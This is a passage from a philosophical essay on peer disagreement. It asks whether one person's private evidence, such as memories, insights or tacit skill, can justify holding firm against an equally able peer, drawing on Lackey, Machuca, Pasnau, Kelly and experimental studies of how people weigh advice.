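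The evidence about memory is more relevant to Lackey's restaurant example. Machuca reports research showing that people whose memories work normally often remember events that never happened, and that false memories can be as vivid as true ones. So I can know that my memory is working normally without knowing that it is accurate. This is a good objection to a witness who recalls a single event and relies on having been sober. It is weaker against someone who has walked to the same restaurant for fifteen years, because she would have corrected a wrong memory of the street the next time she went.

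He also cites studies in which experts unknowingly judged the same thing twice. Forensic examiners sometimes reached different conclusions about the same fingerprint, and judges at a major wine competition gave the same score to only 18 per cent of the wines they tasted twice. Presumably most of these experts felt fit for work both times. Their judgments were difficult, like the bill and unlike the street name, and we should expect feeling fine to guarantee very little in difficult cases.

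Lackey treats my ignorance of my opponent's condition as a point in my favour. Machuca's last objection is that this ignorance is a reason for caution. For all I know, my opponent has evidence that I lack, is more able than I am, or is using his abilities better on this occasion. If I demote him without knowing whether any of this is true, I am judging on limited information. Machuca invites readers to remember occasions when they dismissed an opponent because they were sure of their own care and intelligence, and later found that the opponent had been better informed.

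Lackey and Machuca are partly talking about different kinds of ignorance. If I know nothing about Jack's condition today, I should assume that he is as likely to be unfit as anyone else. Having checked myself, I can reasonably think that I am a little less likely to be unfit than he is, so not knowing his condition does favour me. But not knowing what evidence he has gives neither of us an advantage. My Thai may have moved to State Street last week, and Jack may have walked past it yesterday, or he may just as easily be thinking of a different restaurant. Until I ask, I have no idea whether his evidence is better or worse than mine, and being sober doesn't help me find out.

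Machuca's own example is religious. He is not a believer, but philosophers he respects, such as Alvin Plantinga, hold that God has given people a faculty for sensing the divine. Machuca thinks he cannot rule out that they have this faculty and he lacks it, or that he has it but it is not working. He would presumably not notice the absence of a faculty he had never used, so checking his own condition would not settle the matter.

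### When the peer has checked too

Personal information therefore breaks the tie in fairly few cases. Ordinary mistakes must be rare enough that unfitness or insincerity is the likely explanation of the dispute. I must also have checked myself for the kinds of unfitness I could notice, and have no comparable assurance about the other person. The lunch guest case qualifies at first, as does the case of the colleague who denies over coffee that 2+2 equals 4. Careful Checking qualifies unless Joe lets me watch. The restaurant case qualifies more weakly, because people misremember streets and restaurants move.

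In all of these cases my advantage should shrink when I learn that the other person has checked themselves as carefully as I have. Their word alone doesn't fully restore the tie, because a drunk or joking person would often say the same thing, so in one row of the table the chance that my neighbour is unfit falls only by half. If I then see him pass a test that a drunk person would probably fail, my confidence should move closer to 50 per cent. Someone whose belief stays just as firm after all this is either relying on the belief itself, which Independence forbids, or has further evidence that the other person lacks.

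The exception is claims so secure that I would sooner doubt the test than the claim. If a colleague passes every test of sobriety and still denies that 2+2 equals 4, hardly anybody thinks my confidence that it does should fall to 50 per cent. This is partly because I have much more evidence about the sum than my own condition provides. Everybody else I have met agrees with me, as the colleague knows, and I have spent a lifetime counting things. I would keep most of my confidence even if I had slept badly.

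Knowing his own state of mind helps van Inwagen very little in his dispute with Lewis about free will. Able and clear-headed philosophers regularly reach opposite conclusions on the subject, so the dispute is hardly a sign that either man is unfit. Personal information also concerns a person's present condition, whereas he and Lewis disagreed for years. Drink or a bad night's sleep would not have kept Lewis a compatibilist for that long. Only something lasting could explain the disagreement, such as a bias, a difference in training or an insight that one of them really had, and neither man could check for these in the way he could check whether he was sober.

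## Can one peer's private evidence be stronger or of a better kind?

Van Inwagen had no way to check whether he or Lewis had the real insight, but people in other disputes sometimes can. So premise 3 of the matching-claim objection, that I have no independent reason to think my private evidence is better than my peer's, is true of some people and false of others. Peers who make equal claims for their evidence may still have unequal evidence. For example, two job applicants may each hand over a sealed reference and call it excellent, when one contains warm praise from a demanding employer and the other contains three polite lines. The person hiring has to treat the applicants alike until somebody opens the envelopes or finds another way to tell the references apart.

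### Not knowing which evidence is stronger

King imagines two detectives, Holmes and Mason, who have the same evidence in a murder case except for one clue, which only Holmes has. The clue establishes that the defendant is guilty. The two are peers on any relaxed definition, yet Holmes can reasonably go on believing that the defendant is guilty when Mason disagrees.

Holmes knows that he has the clue and that Mason lacks it, but with an insight, I usually don't know how strong mine is or how strong my peer's is. Whitaker took this ignorance as a reason to let people keep their own view, but King thinks it is a problem for them. Exact equals may be rare, he says, but it is more common for people to be unsure who is better placed. He suggests that a sceptic could use the principle that if I know somebody denies p, and I have no reason to think that my position makes me more likely to be right,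 then I am not rational in believing p. King thinks it plausible that my belief would lose some of its support even if my evidence were in fact better and I had judged it correctly while the other person blundered. He leaves open how often people are in this situation and whether a reason to think oneself better placed must be independent of the dispute.

The arithmetic supports King, but it also shows how ignorance differs from known equality. Suppose that the public evidence leaves p at 50 per cent. Either Ruth's insights are right 90 per cent of the time and Sam's only two times in three, or the other way round, and nobody knows which. Ruth has an insight for p and Sam has one against it. If Ruth's insights are the better ones, the probability of p is 82 per cent, and if Sam's are, it is 18 per cent. With no reason to favour either possibility, she should be at 50 per cent, just as she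 would be if she knew that the insights were equally good. So her ignorance does not justify holding firm.

She could still find out whose insights are better. If she learned a fact that made it 75 per cent likely that hers were, her probability for p would rise to 66 per cent. If she already knew that the insights were equally good, there would be no such fact to learn.

### Signs that one side's evidence is better

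Withheld facts are the easiest private evidence to compare, because their owner can often disclose part of them. In the earlier example, one person has promised not to show anyone the document proving Jane's fraud, and her colleague claims to have a secret document that clears Jane. She may still be free to say that an auditor who opens the March accounts will find a payment of a certain size to a company that doesn't exist. Suppose she would get such a detail right 95 per cent of the time if she had the document and 1 per cent of the time if she were bluffing. If an auditor then finds the payment, that result is 95 times as likely if she has the document as if she is bluffing. Her colleague can offer a detail of his own. If it is false, she has an independent reason to prefer her evidence. If he refuses to offer one, that counts for less, because his promise may be stricter than hers.

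She could also write down what the document says, seal the paper, and give it to him to open when her promise lapses. This wouldn't prove anything now, but a bluffer would be reluctant to do it.

Tacit skill is harder to disclose, but it leaves a record. Suppose that one chicken sexer has judged 95 per cent of her chicks correctly and another 80 per cent, over thousands of chicks each. If their mistakes are independent and they disagree about the next chick, the probability that the first is right is 83 per cent. We can work this out from their records even though neither can describe what they see.

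The record has to be for the right kind of question. In King's example, a golfer's caddy has a lower IQ than the golfer but is better at reading short putts, so the golfer should listen to the caddy about whether a five-foot putt will break to the left. Robert Pasnau (2014), in *Veiled Disagreement*, argues that people should compare their reliability on the narrowest kind of question for which they have information. In his example, someone gets about 90 per cent of arithmetic problems right overall, but about 98 per cent of word problems and only 60 per cent of problems with graphs. If that person disagrees about a graph with a friend who gets 80 per cent of every kind right, the friend is probably right, despite being worse at arithmetic overall.

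The narrowest question would be how reliable my peer is on the exact point we dispute. I could answer that only by deciding which of us is right, so it can't help me decide. For broader questions about reliability, Pasnau asks only for estimates. He compares people by their expected reliability, the average of the levels of reliability they might have, weighted by how likely each level seems. Two people can be peers in this sense even if nobody knows how reliable either of them is.

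He treats feelings of confidence in the same way. If I feel sure of my answer to a graph problem, but I always feel sure after working through graph problems, then I should ignore the feeling and keep my confidence at 60 per cent. The same reasoning applies to insights, so the vividness of an insight is a reason to trust it only if my vivid insights have been right more often than my faint ones.

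Track records could show whose private evidence is better, but King says they are often hard to come by. Machuca adds that people tend to notice their successes and overlook their failures, and seldom know their opponents' records well enough to compare. He thinks it is extremely difficult even to say who the experts are in religion, morality, politics and philosophy.

When there is no record of how often a person's judgments were right, how the person acquired the skill can serve as a rough substitute. A baker who judges dough by touch finds out within hours whether the loaf has risen, and has done so thousands of times. A recruiter who judges applicants by feel learns slowly how the people he hired turned out, and never learns how the people he rejected would have done. Each may have thirty years of practice and feel equally sure, but the baker has had far more chances to lose bad habits.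 The subject must also contain some pattern to learn. Somebody who has watched a fair roulette wheel for thirty years has had quick, clear feedback on every guess and still cannot predict the next spin. Two philosophers who have both spent twenty years on free will are in the recruiter's position or a worse one, since neither has ever had a judgment corrected by an outcome.

The strength of private evidence also depends on whether its owner stands to gain from it. Kelly says that if I have great trouble being objective about my own work and you don't, I have a reason to defer to your judgment of it. A novelist would probably feel that her book was good whether or not it was, so her feeling has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Her feeling that a chapter has failed is better evidence, since she would rather the chapter had succeeded. In many disputes, though, both sides have about as much at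 stake. Two scholars who have defended opposing views in print for decades would both be embarrassed to give them up.

Personal information will rarely matter on hard questions, because one person's being in better condition than the other will rarely make a difference there.

Insights are the hardest kind of private evidence to compare because many of them leave no record of successes and failures. Mathematical hunches are an exception. If two mathematicians have opposite hunches about an unproved proposition, they can check how many of their earlier hunches were later proved or refuted. They may also be able to make conflicting predictions, for example about whether a computer search of the first billion cases will find a counterexample. Someone can also partly disclose an insight if she can say which premise of the other side's argument it makes her doubt, so that both people can examine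 that premise. But van Inwagen had already told Lewis everything he could, without changing Lewis's mind.

A check is useful only if genuine evidence and an illusion would give different results. Machuca discusses the claim that a religious vision must have been real because it made the person morally better or gave them a purpose in life. He answers that the joy, gratitude and humility that come with such an experience could cause the same changes even if the vision was a delusion. The changes are then about as likely either way, so they support neither explanation. By contrast, if a vision told somebody where a stranger had buried a box, anyone could check it by digging there.

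Machuca also describes a case in which he later thought he had dismissed someone's account too quickly. When he was visiting the Argentine city of Concordia, a woman told him that she and three other people had been praying at the foot of a large wooden Christ when they all saw it weep blood. Machuca, who is an agnostic, attributed this to collective hallucination. He would have had reason to dismiss her account if he had known that she had a history of psychotic episodes, took psychedelic drugs or habitually made things up, but he knew of nothing like that. His only basis for dismissing it was the hallucination theory itself, and he thinks he can't rule out that some religious experiences are genuine, since intelligent and careful people say they have had them.

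### Weighing a dispute without knowing which side is mine

A person who looks for signs that one side's evidence is better will be tempted to find them on her own side. Pasnau proposes a way to resist this, adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", as though they didn't know their own place in society. In Pasnau's version, I imagine that I know every detail of a dispute except which party I am. I know what the two sides agree on, what they contest, their arguments and how confident each is. I set aside my own opinion on p and on any other contested claim that bears on it, then ask which party is more likely to be right.

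The proposal is meant to solve a problem about how much of my own reasoning I may use. In Pasnau's example, Anna and Tommy give different answers to a word problem. Anna knows nothing about Tommy's ability and expects him to be about as good at mathematics as she is. She solved the problem with an equation, but then learns that he answers "c" to every word problem. She should obviously stop treating him as her peer. But on Pasnau's reading of Elga, she may consider only things like the kind of problem, her confidence and the care she took. She may not consider the steps of anyone's reasoning, because retracing her own would just convince her again that she was right. This rule prevents her from begging the question, but also from taking into account what is wrong with Tommy's method.

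Behind the veil she can compare the two methods in full, as long as she doesn't favour one because it is hers. She sees that one person used an equation and the other always picks "c". Even Tommy would presumably admit that the equation is the better method, so she can rely on its merits.

If Tommy kept defending his method, its merits would be in dispute, and Anna would have to be neutral about them too. Pasnau replies that she could in fact consult countless other people, whose preference for equations would outweigh Tommy's opinion. If she could ask only Tommy, or if everyone around her thought like him, Pasnau finds it at least credible that she should suspend judgment. This reply works for arithmetic but not for free will, where the other people one could consult are also divided.

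Pasnau also applies the veil to Lackey's restaurant dispute, calling the two people Maureen and Tim. If Maureen knows little about Tim's grounds, then from behind the veil she sees one person with many vivid memories of the place and another whose grounds are unknown. She can favour the person with the memories, who is in fact herself. If she learns that Tim's memories are just as strong, she has no basis for choosing. Pasnau adds that Maureen is badly placed to judge some things about herself, since she would probably have heard people talk if Tim were losing his mind but might be the last to know if she were losing hers.

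He largely leaves aside disputes in which the two sides have different evidence, but his method extends to them easily. Behind the veil I have neither Ruth's insight nor Sam's, but I know what sort of insight each of them has, how often that person's insights of the same sort have been right, and whether the person had something to gain. Suppose that Ruth's insight favours p and Sam's counts against it, that nine in ten of Ruth's have been right and six in ten of Sam's, and that the public evidence leaves p at 50 per cent. Then p is 86 per cent likely, and I have to accept that figure whether I turn out to be Ruth or Sam. The veil excludes only the fact that one of the insights is mine, so every real difference between them still counts.

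Ruth may complain that the veil also keeps out what she cares about, that p strikes her as true. She would be right that behind it she knows only that p strikes somebody as true, and anyone who agrees with Wedgwood that people may rely directly on their own intuitions will refuse to go behind the veil. Pasnau doesn't claim to have an argument against such a person. He assumes from the start that my beliefs deserve no special weight for being mine, and he uses the veil to work out what follows. The case against Wedgwood has to come from elsewhere, for example from Mogensen's philosopher whose intuition changes during a cigarette break.

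Pasnau accepts the obvious objection that nobody can forget who they are and what they think, but he calls the veil an ideal to aim at. He compares it with supposing something for the sake of argument, which people can do without believing it. Ruth can get much the same effect more simply by writing down her reasons for thinking her insight is better, swapping the names, and seeing whether she would still find the reasons convincing. "Nine of her last ten hunches were right" passes this test, but "She can just see that it's true" doesn't, because Sam could write the same sentence.

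The veil can't settle disputes in which the two sides disagree about what makes evidence good, because it excludes each side's standards along with its conclusions. Pasnau lets the parties consider the fact that one of them has a degree from a famous university, but not a contested opinion about what the degree is worth. Machuca describes religious disputes in which even the basic sources of knowledge are contested. Whether a vision of the Virgin Mary is a hallucination depends partly on whether people should trust science alone or revelation as well, and neither side can defend its basic sources of knowledge without relying on them.

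### Insistence as a signal

People sometimes offer their own persistence as a sign that they have good private evidence. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the Overcoming Bias post on disagreeing with Lewis, argued in reply to Bricker that persistence is a weak sign. Bricker had said that clever opponents' views carry some weight, but that the evidence of one's own thought may outweigh them.

Hanson argues that if people insisted on their views only when their evidence was unusually strong, anyone who met with insistence would have a good reason to change their mind, and the disagreement would end. But in fact people on both sides keep insisting. Hanson concludes that someone who prefers their own thoughts to the opinions of able opponents is usually overconfident and seldom has powerful private evidence.

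A peer's insistence is a better sign of strong private evidence when people without such evidence rarely insist. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person has strong private evidence in one dispute out of ten and always insists when they have it. If people without it insist 5 per cent of the time, someone who insists has strong evidence 69 per cent of the time. If people without it insist 60 per cent of the time, the figure is 16 per cent, little higher than the 10 per cent before anyone insisted.

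The argument has a gap, because continuing disagreement doesn't by itself show that people insist too often. Perhaps they insist only when they should, and their listeners are too stubborn to give way. But when two people insist against each other, each is also refusing to listen, so the gap doesn't help either of them blame the other.

Hanson asks anyone who insists on their own view how sure they can be that they aren't showing the usual overconfidence. A person can find part of the answer in her other disputes. If she gives way nine times out of ten and holds firm on the tenth, she and her peers have a reason to take the tenth seriously. Van Inwagen can't appeal to such a record to defend his view on free will, since he admits to disagreeing with able philosophers about many things.

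Bricker had a better defence than insistence, which was that most philosophers accept a principle that conflicts with Lewis's view of possible worlds. Hanson agreed that this counted substantially in Bricker's favour, because one very clever man is more likely to have made a mistake than the vast majority of his profession. This reason is public, and it would look just as good to someone who didn't know whether he was Bricker or Lewis.

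### When the better evidence is mine but I can't tell

Pasnau assumes that my response to a disagreement should depend on the information I have access to, and as far as he knows, everyone who writes on the subject agrees. But an externalist can answer the matching-claim objection by granting premise 3 and denying that it matters, because what matters is whose evidence is in fact good. On this view, if one of two peers has a genuine insight and the other has a delusion, the first has the better-founded belief, even if she can't cite a reason for thinking so.

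Alvin Plantinga's view of religion is an example. Machuca lists him among the exclusivists, who hold that one religion is right where others conflict with it. If God has given people a faculty for sensing the divine, and it works in a believer but not in her atheist friend, then her evidence is much better than his, however similar their claims sound. But the two friends disagree about whether God exists, so neither can use the faculty to settle who has the better evidence. Machuca also counts Plantinga among the externalists who accept that an unanswered reason for doubt can undermine a belief. For them, the believer's belief may be undermined even if her faculty works, once she takes her friend's disagreement as such a reason.

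Kelly gives a fuller argument in his 2005 paper. Suppose that I am no cleverer than you, no better informed and no better at reasoning, and that we examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. I think you have misjudged the evidence, and Kelly asks why I shouldn't treat that as a relevant difference between us. I need only think that I did better this time, not that I am the better judge in general, since two chess players of equal skill don't always draw. Whether I am reasonable will then typically depend on whether I did do better. If the evidence supports my conclusion, it is reasonable for me to hold firm but not for you, even if you defend yourself in the same words.

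The chess comparison leaves out the important fact that both players can see who has won. A closer comparison would be a game after which each player sincerely believed he had given checkmate. One of them might be right, but neither could treat his own impression as settling the result.

Kelly's argument also gives less support to private evidence than it may seem to. He describes a case in which you and I have the same evidence and don't know of each other. You draw the conclusion that the evidence supports, and I draw the opposite one. When we meet, we each have the original evidence plus two conflicting opinions. If the opinions have equal weight, they offset each other, and the original evidence still favours your conclusion. Ruth and Sam likewise returned to what the public evidence supported after their insights had cancelled. Only the shared evidence still has an effect after we meet,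 so the argument doesn't protect a private insight.

Kelly suggests that once I have seen all your evidence, your opinion may add nothing to it. He compares this to how a car insurer gives weight to a driver's being a teenager because teenagers as a group are more reckless. If the insurer knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it should ignore his age. But Kelly agrees that when I can't see your evidence, I should treat your opinion as a stand-in for it. Ruth can't see Sam's evidence, so by Kelly's own reasoning she should give weight to Sam's opinion. Kelly also sets aside beliefs that are rational without resting on other reasons, which Plantinga calls "properly basic", and suspects that they need very different treatment. A belief that rests on a bare insight may well be one of them.

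Someone could still extend Kelly's view by saying that whoever has the genuine insight may hold firm. Lackey's story of the roommate who was drugged without his knowledge is a good test of this, because it is clear which belief has the better source. Suppose both roommates accept Lackey's verdict that the sober one's belief is better justified. Each then has to work out who is sober. The woman says she feels normal and can plainly see their friend at the table, and the man says he feels normal and can plainly see an empty chair. Neither can tell which of them is sober, so neither can use the verdict to decide what to believe.

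An externalist may answer that this is unfair to the sober roommate. A dreamer can't tell that he is dreaming, but it doesn't follow that someone who is awake can't tell that she is awake. Perhaps only the drugged roommate is unable to tell what condition he is in. This answer is good if the sober roommate has no reason for doubt, but much weaker once she has one. Suppose a doctor who doesn't know which roommate took the drug calls to say that one of them did, that it has no noticeable signs, and that it makes people see someone who isn't there as often as it makes them miss someone who is. What the sober roommate sees is exactly what she might see if she were the drugged one, so she shouldn't trust her own eyes over her roommate's without further evidence. Even without the call, a sincere and apparently healthy roommate who sees an empty chair gives her a similar but weaker reason for doubt.

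She can look for more evidence, for instance by asking a neighbour to come in. If the neighbour also sees the friend at the table, everybody can agree that the sober roommate's belief had the better source all along. That doesn't settle how confident she should have been before the neighbour came, when she had only her own impression and her roommate's. An externalist and Machuca could accept both points, because they answer different questions. Van Inwagen had no similar independent check when he had to decide how confident to be about free will.

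## How do people weigh their own private evidence against a peer's?

In many psychology experiments, a person answers a question, learns that somebody else gave a different answer, and then decides whether to change their own. Each person has some private evidence, because neither can hand over the memory or impression behind their answer. The experimenters know the correct answers, so they can compare how much weight people give to the other person's answer with how much they ought to give it. Nobody can make that comparison for a disagreement about free will, where the correct answer isn't known, and a vague memory of when a canal opened is not much like a philosophical insight. But the experiments do show what people tend to do when all they know is that someone else disagrees.

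### How far people move towards another answer

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 undergraduates to date 15 events from the past 300 years. He then showed them each question again, with their own estimate and another student's, which a computer had picked at random from a pool of 50. In his sample question, someone who has dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 learns that "advisor K" said 1830. The students then gave a final estimate, and earned a shekel for each one that was more accurate than average.

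Yaniv measured how far each student moved towards the other estimate, as a share of the distance between the two. A student who moved from 1905 to 1890 when the other estimate was 1830 would have moved 15 years out of 75, giving the other estimate a weight of 0.2. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. The students had no good reason to favour their own first estimates, which were wrong by 56.1 years on average, compared with 49.6 for the other estimates.

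Averaging gave the wrong result for Ruth's and Sam's probabilities, but it suits dates, because two people's errors in dating an event partly cancel, like the errors of two measuring instruments. If the errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, the best weight to put on the other estimate is

$$w = \frac{e_1^2}{e_1^2+e_2^2}$$

where $e_1$ is the typical size of my error and $e_2$ the typical size of the other person's. Equally good judges should each use 0.5. A weight of 0.27 would be right for someone whose adviser's errors were about 1.6 times as large as her own. Yaniv also used the true dates to work out afterwards which weights would have served the students best, and these averaged 0.44.

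The students lost surprisingly little accuracy by favouring their own estimates. Their average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8, about 20 per cent, and Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight they gave the peer's estimate would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The formula suggests this is because, when two estimates are equally good, a steady weight of 0.27 already cuts the typical error by 22 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for averaging them.

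But people don't give a peer's estimate the same weight every time. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats psychologists Soll and Larrick's warning that an average weight near 0.3 may hide quite different responses. In Yaniv's data, 58 per cent of the weights were 0.3 or lower, 22 per cent were 0.7 or higher, and only 20 per cent fell in between. Choosing a side is much worse than compromising. A student who kept her own date 73 per cent of the time, and otherwise adopted the other one outright, would also average 0.27, but she would gain nothing if she chose at random. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* cites Soll and Larrick's 2009 work for the conclusion that people in such experiments would perform better and earn more if they took more advice.

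The bias towards oneself extends beyond students guessing dates. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 sets of data on 17,296 people and found that people moved, on average, 39 per cent of the way towards the advice. The figure was 37 per cent when the experimenters gave no sign of whether the adviser was good or bad, for instance by calling them only "another participant". That is the closest case to a peer, and moving that far would be right only if the adviser's errors were typically 1.3 times as large as one's own. The true figure may be lower, because Bailey and her colleagues found signs that studies in which people moved less had gone unpublished, and the usual method counts people who move away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

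People give more weight to an adviser they are told is good, but not much more. They moved 32 per cent of the way towards advisers whom the experimenters described as poor and 48 per cent towards those described as good. The second figure is close to equal weight, which *Context of advice* points out is too little for an adviser who is more accurate than oneself.

Bailey and colleagues found that when people knew nothing about an adviser, they gave the advice a weight of 35 per cent on questions with a definite answer and 55 per cent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of share prices. So people may be more willing to give way when nobody can look up the answer. I don't expect this to hold for philosophers, who have usually defended their answers in print, whereas the people in these studies had formed theirs a few minutes earlier.

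All this supports treating the two sides of a matching claim alike, since people favoured their own answers when they had no better grounds for them. But people also seem to have some idea of how much they know. Yaniv found that the half of his students who made smaller errors gave the other estimate a weight of 0.20, while the other half gave it 0.33.

In a second study, with 48 people, he varied how far the other estimate was from the person's own. The more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to estimates close to theirs and only 0.17 to distant ones, while the less knowledgeable half gave about 0.5 at every distance. A person who knows from other evidence that she is good at dates may reasonably suspect that a very different date is the other person's mistake, and the more knowledgeable half did make much smaller errors, 35 years on average against 64. Without such evidence, dismissing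 an estimate because it is far from one's own looks like a breach of Independence, since each estimate is equally far from the other.

A third study, with 76 people, gives the most encouraging evidence that people can learn from a peer's answer alone. Yaniv made up the other estimates by adding years to each person's own estimate or subtracting them, so that half were shifted towards the truth and half away from it. Participants weren't told which were which, but they gave more weight to the helpful ones. In the more knowledgeable half, the weights on distant estimates were 0.27 for helpful ones and 0.18 for unhelpful ones. Yaniv presumes that the helpful ones brought more supporting memories to mind. If so, hearing a peer's answer can remind people of evidence they had overlooked, which helps them choose between the two answers without either person explaining anything. The effect was small,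 though, and overall accuracy barely improved.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already measured the weight people give to advice in three studies and what they would pay for it in a fourth. They too found that people discount advice. They also found that advisers gain a reputation quickly, and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. A peer's standing may therefore be fragile. For example, Ruth could count Sam as her equal for years, then stop after a few disagreements in which she thinks he is wrong.

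### Whether the preference follows the reasons

Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the other person's. This is close to the philosophical case for giving first-hand evidence more weight. If he is right, people may be favouring evidence they really have, even if they give it too much weight.

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested this by disguising people's own answers as someone else's. They asked 99 people online to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. They then reminded them of each answer, showed them an answer attributed to another participant, which was normally the correct figure, and let them revise. For one country, they swapped the labels, so someone who had said 72 would see 67 as her own answer and 72 as the other participant's.

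If people favour their answers because of the reasons behind them, she should have moved back towards 72. Afterwards the researchers described the trick and asked whether people had noticed it. On average, the 76 who said no moved only 39 per cent of the way towards their real answer, so they stayed closer to a number they had never given. This was still more than the 23 per cent they moved on the other seven questions, so their original reasons may have influenced them somewhat.

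Trouche and his co-authors suspected that familiarity was responsible instead, because people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have come across it before. So they ran three more experiments, in which they took the answers from two questions and presented each person's answer to one as their answer to the other. Both numbers were then equally familiar or, after the researchers subtracted a year from each, equally unfamiliar.

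| Experiment | People who noticed nothing | Weight on a genuine "other" answer | Weight on their own answer in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number as own answer | 76 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Answers swapped between two questions | 84 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Swapped, with a year subtracted | 33 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Swapped, answering as fast as possible | 37 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In every experiment, people preferred the number labelled as their own. They favoured it just as much in the last experiment, where they had less time to think, and people who took longer did not favour it more. This suggests that the preference did not come from thinking up new reasons on the spot.

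This is limited evidence about insight, because people answered each question within seconds and may never have had real reasons, and two of the samples were small. Somebody who has thought about free will for twenty years is unlikely to mistake compatibilism for her own view because a screen labels it as hers. A participant whose record shows that she answered 67 can infer that she had some grounds for it, even if she has forgotten them. But the other participant presumably had some grounds for 72, so this inference gives her no reason to favour 67.

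The experiments undermine the argument that my preference for my own answer must come from seeing the grounds for it. People favored the answer labeled as theirs even when the label was on the wrong answer. In earlier experiments with similar tricks, people who missed a switch could defend an opinion opposite to the one they had given a few minutes before. So being able to give reasons for a view, and finding them convincing, is weak evidence that those reasons led me to it.

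Trouche and colleagues also describe a study by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people who saw other people's opinions before they could form their own took them into account in a largely unbiased way. This is roughly what Pasnau's veil requires, and people seem able to do it as long as they don't yet have a side. It's less help to people who already have one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) add that people with a prior opinion give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them, which can't be right if those opinions are independent.

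Trouche and his co-authors think the habit of discounting advice evolved because other people's interests rarely match our own, which makes it sensible to be wary until we have a reason to trust the speaker or have heard a good argument. In three studies, *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people took more advice when they trusted the adviser more and when they were less confident in their own estimate. Trouche and his co-authors' argument is a fair defence of how we treat strangers, who may want something from us. But it does not cover a peer whom I already know to be honest, and it gives no one a reason to rank their own insight higher than a peer's.

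### What pairs gain by comparing confidence

So far each person has known only the other's answer. If they can also tell each other how sure they are, they may be able to judge whose private evidence is stronger on a particular occasion.

The best-known experiment is by Bahrami and colleagues, from 2010. *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes how two people sat in a darkened room, each with their own screen. Both screens showed the same two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display contained six patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person pressed a button to say which display it was in. If they gave the same answer, they went on to the next trial. If they gave different answers, they talked for as long as they liked and agreed on a joint answer.

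This is an almost pure case of disagreement between people with incommunicable evidence, since neither can show the other what they saw and they can't look again. Yet pairs whose eyesight for the task was about equally good did better together than the better of the two did alone. Talking could change the result only when they disagreed, so the whole gain came from their disagreements. If opposed private evidence always gave equals no reason to favor one answer over the other, they would have settled those disagreements no better than by tossing a coin.

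The gain disappeared when one partner was much worse. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains this by what partners tell each other. It treats an observer's impression as a number, positive if the odd patch seemed to be in the first display and negative if it seemed to be in the second, plus random noise. Ideally, partners would tell each other both the impression and how noisy their impressions usually are. In practice they share only the ratio of the two, which is roughly what "I'm fairly sure" expresses.

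Suppose they add these ratios together and go with the sign of the total. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the partners' sensitivities, which are higher when there is less noise, the sensitivity of the pair comes to

$$\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The signals add up, but so does the noise, which grows by a factor of √2. If the partners also knew how noisy each of them was, they could weight the ratios accordingly and reach $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, which is never lower than the better partner's own sensitivity. Taking the better partner alone as 1.00, the results are:

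| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Pair that shares only confidence | Pair that also knows how reliable each partner is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of the better partner's | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 41% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 1.02 |

A pair that shares only confidence should do as well as its stronger member alone when the weaker member has about 41 per cent of the stronger one's sensitivity. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports that Bahrami and colleagues found a benefit only when this ratio was at least 0.4, which fits the prediction very well.

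Confidence is a usable difference between the two sides, which bears on the matching claim. Peers who are equally reliable in general are rarely equally sure on a given occasion, and the surer one is more often right. *Does interaction matter?* describes a finding that taking the more confident person's answer can beat either person's own answers, even with no contact between them. But this works only if each person's confidence tracks the truth, and does so about equally well.

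Confidence can also mislead. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, later studies by Koriat found that pairs keep relying on it even then, and do worse together than alone. This might happen when a question has a catch and the people who feel surest are those who haven't noticed it. Philosophy probably has many such questions. And if two people have never found out which of their strong convictions were correct, they can't tell whether confidence is a good guide in their dispute.

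Two people may also mean different things by the same words or percentage, as *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes. Pairs can partly fix this by talking. In a study by Fusaroli and colleagues, partners came to use more similar language for how sure they were, and the pairs whose language became more similar gained more accuracy.

Talking has its own drawback, because people become too polite. *Making better decisions in groups* reviews evidence of an "equality bias", a tendency in small groups to give every member's opinion equal weight even when some members are clearly less able. Members also match each other's expressed confidence, which further hides the differences in ability. They may do this to avoid conflict or to share the blame for a hard decision. As a result, a weak member's bad answer makes the group's decision worse.

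This result differs from those of the advice studies, where people gave others too little weight, but the settings also differ. Most people in the advice studies worked alone at a computer and could ignore someone without social consequences, while members of a group have to settle on one answer in each other's company. In both settings, people respond too weakly to evidence about who is more reliable. The advice studies suggest that people would do better to give a peer's matching claim the same weight as their own, but the group studies suggest that equal weighting can also be a lazy habit.

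Perhaps people would weigh their own evidence against a peer's properly if they knew exactly how good they and the peer were at the task. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested this with 89 people. On each trial, participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second. Some dots moved in the same direction, while the rest appeared and disappeared at random. Participants marked the direction and said how likely they were to be right, then saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer.

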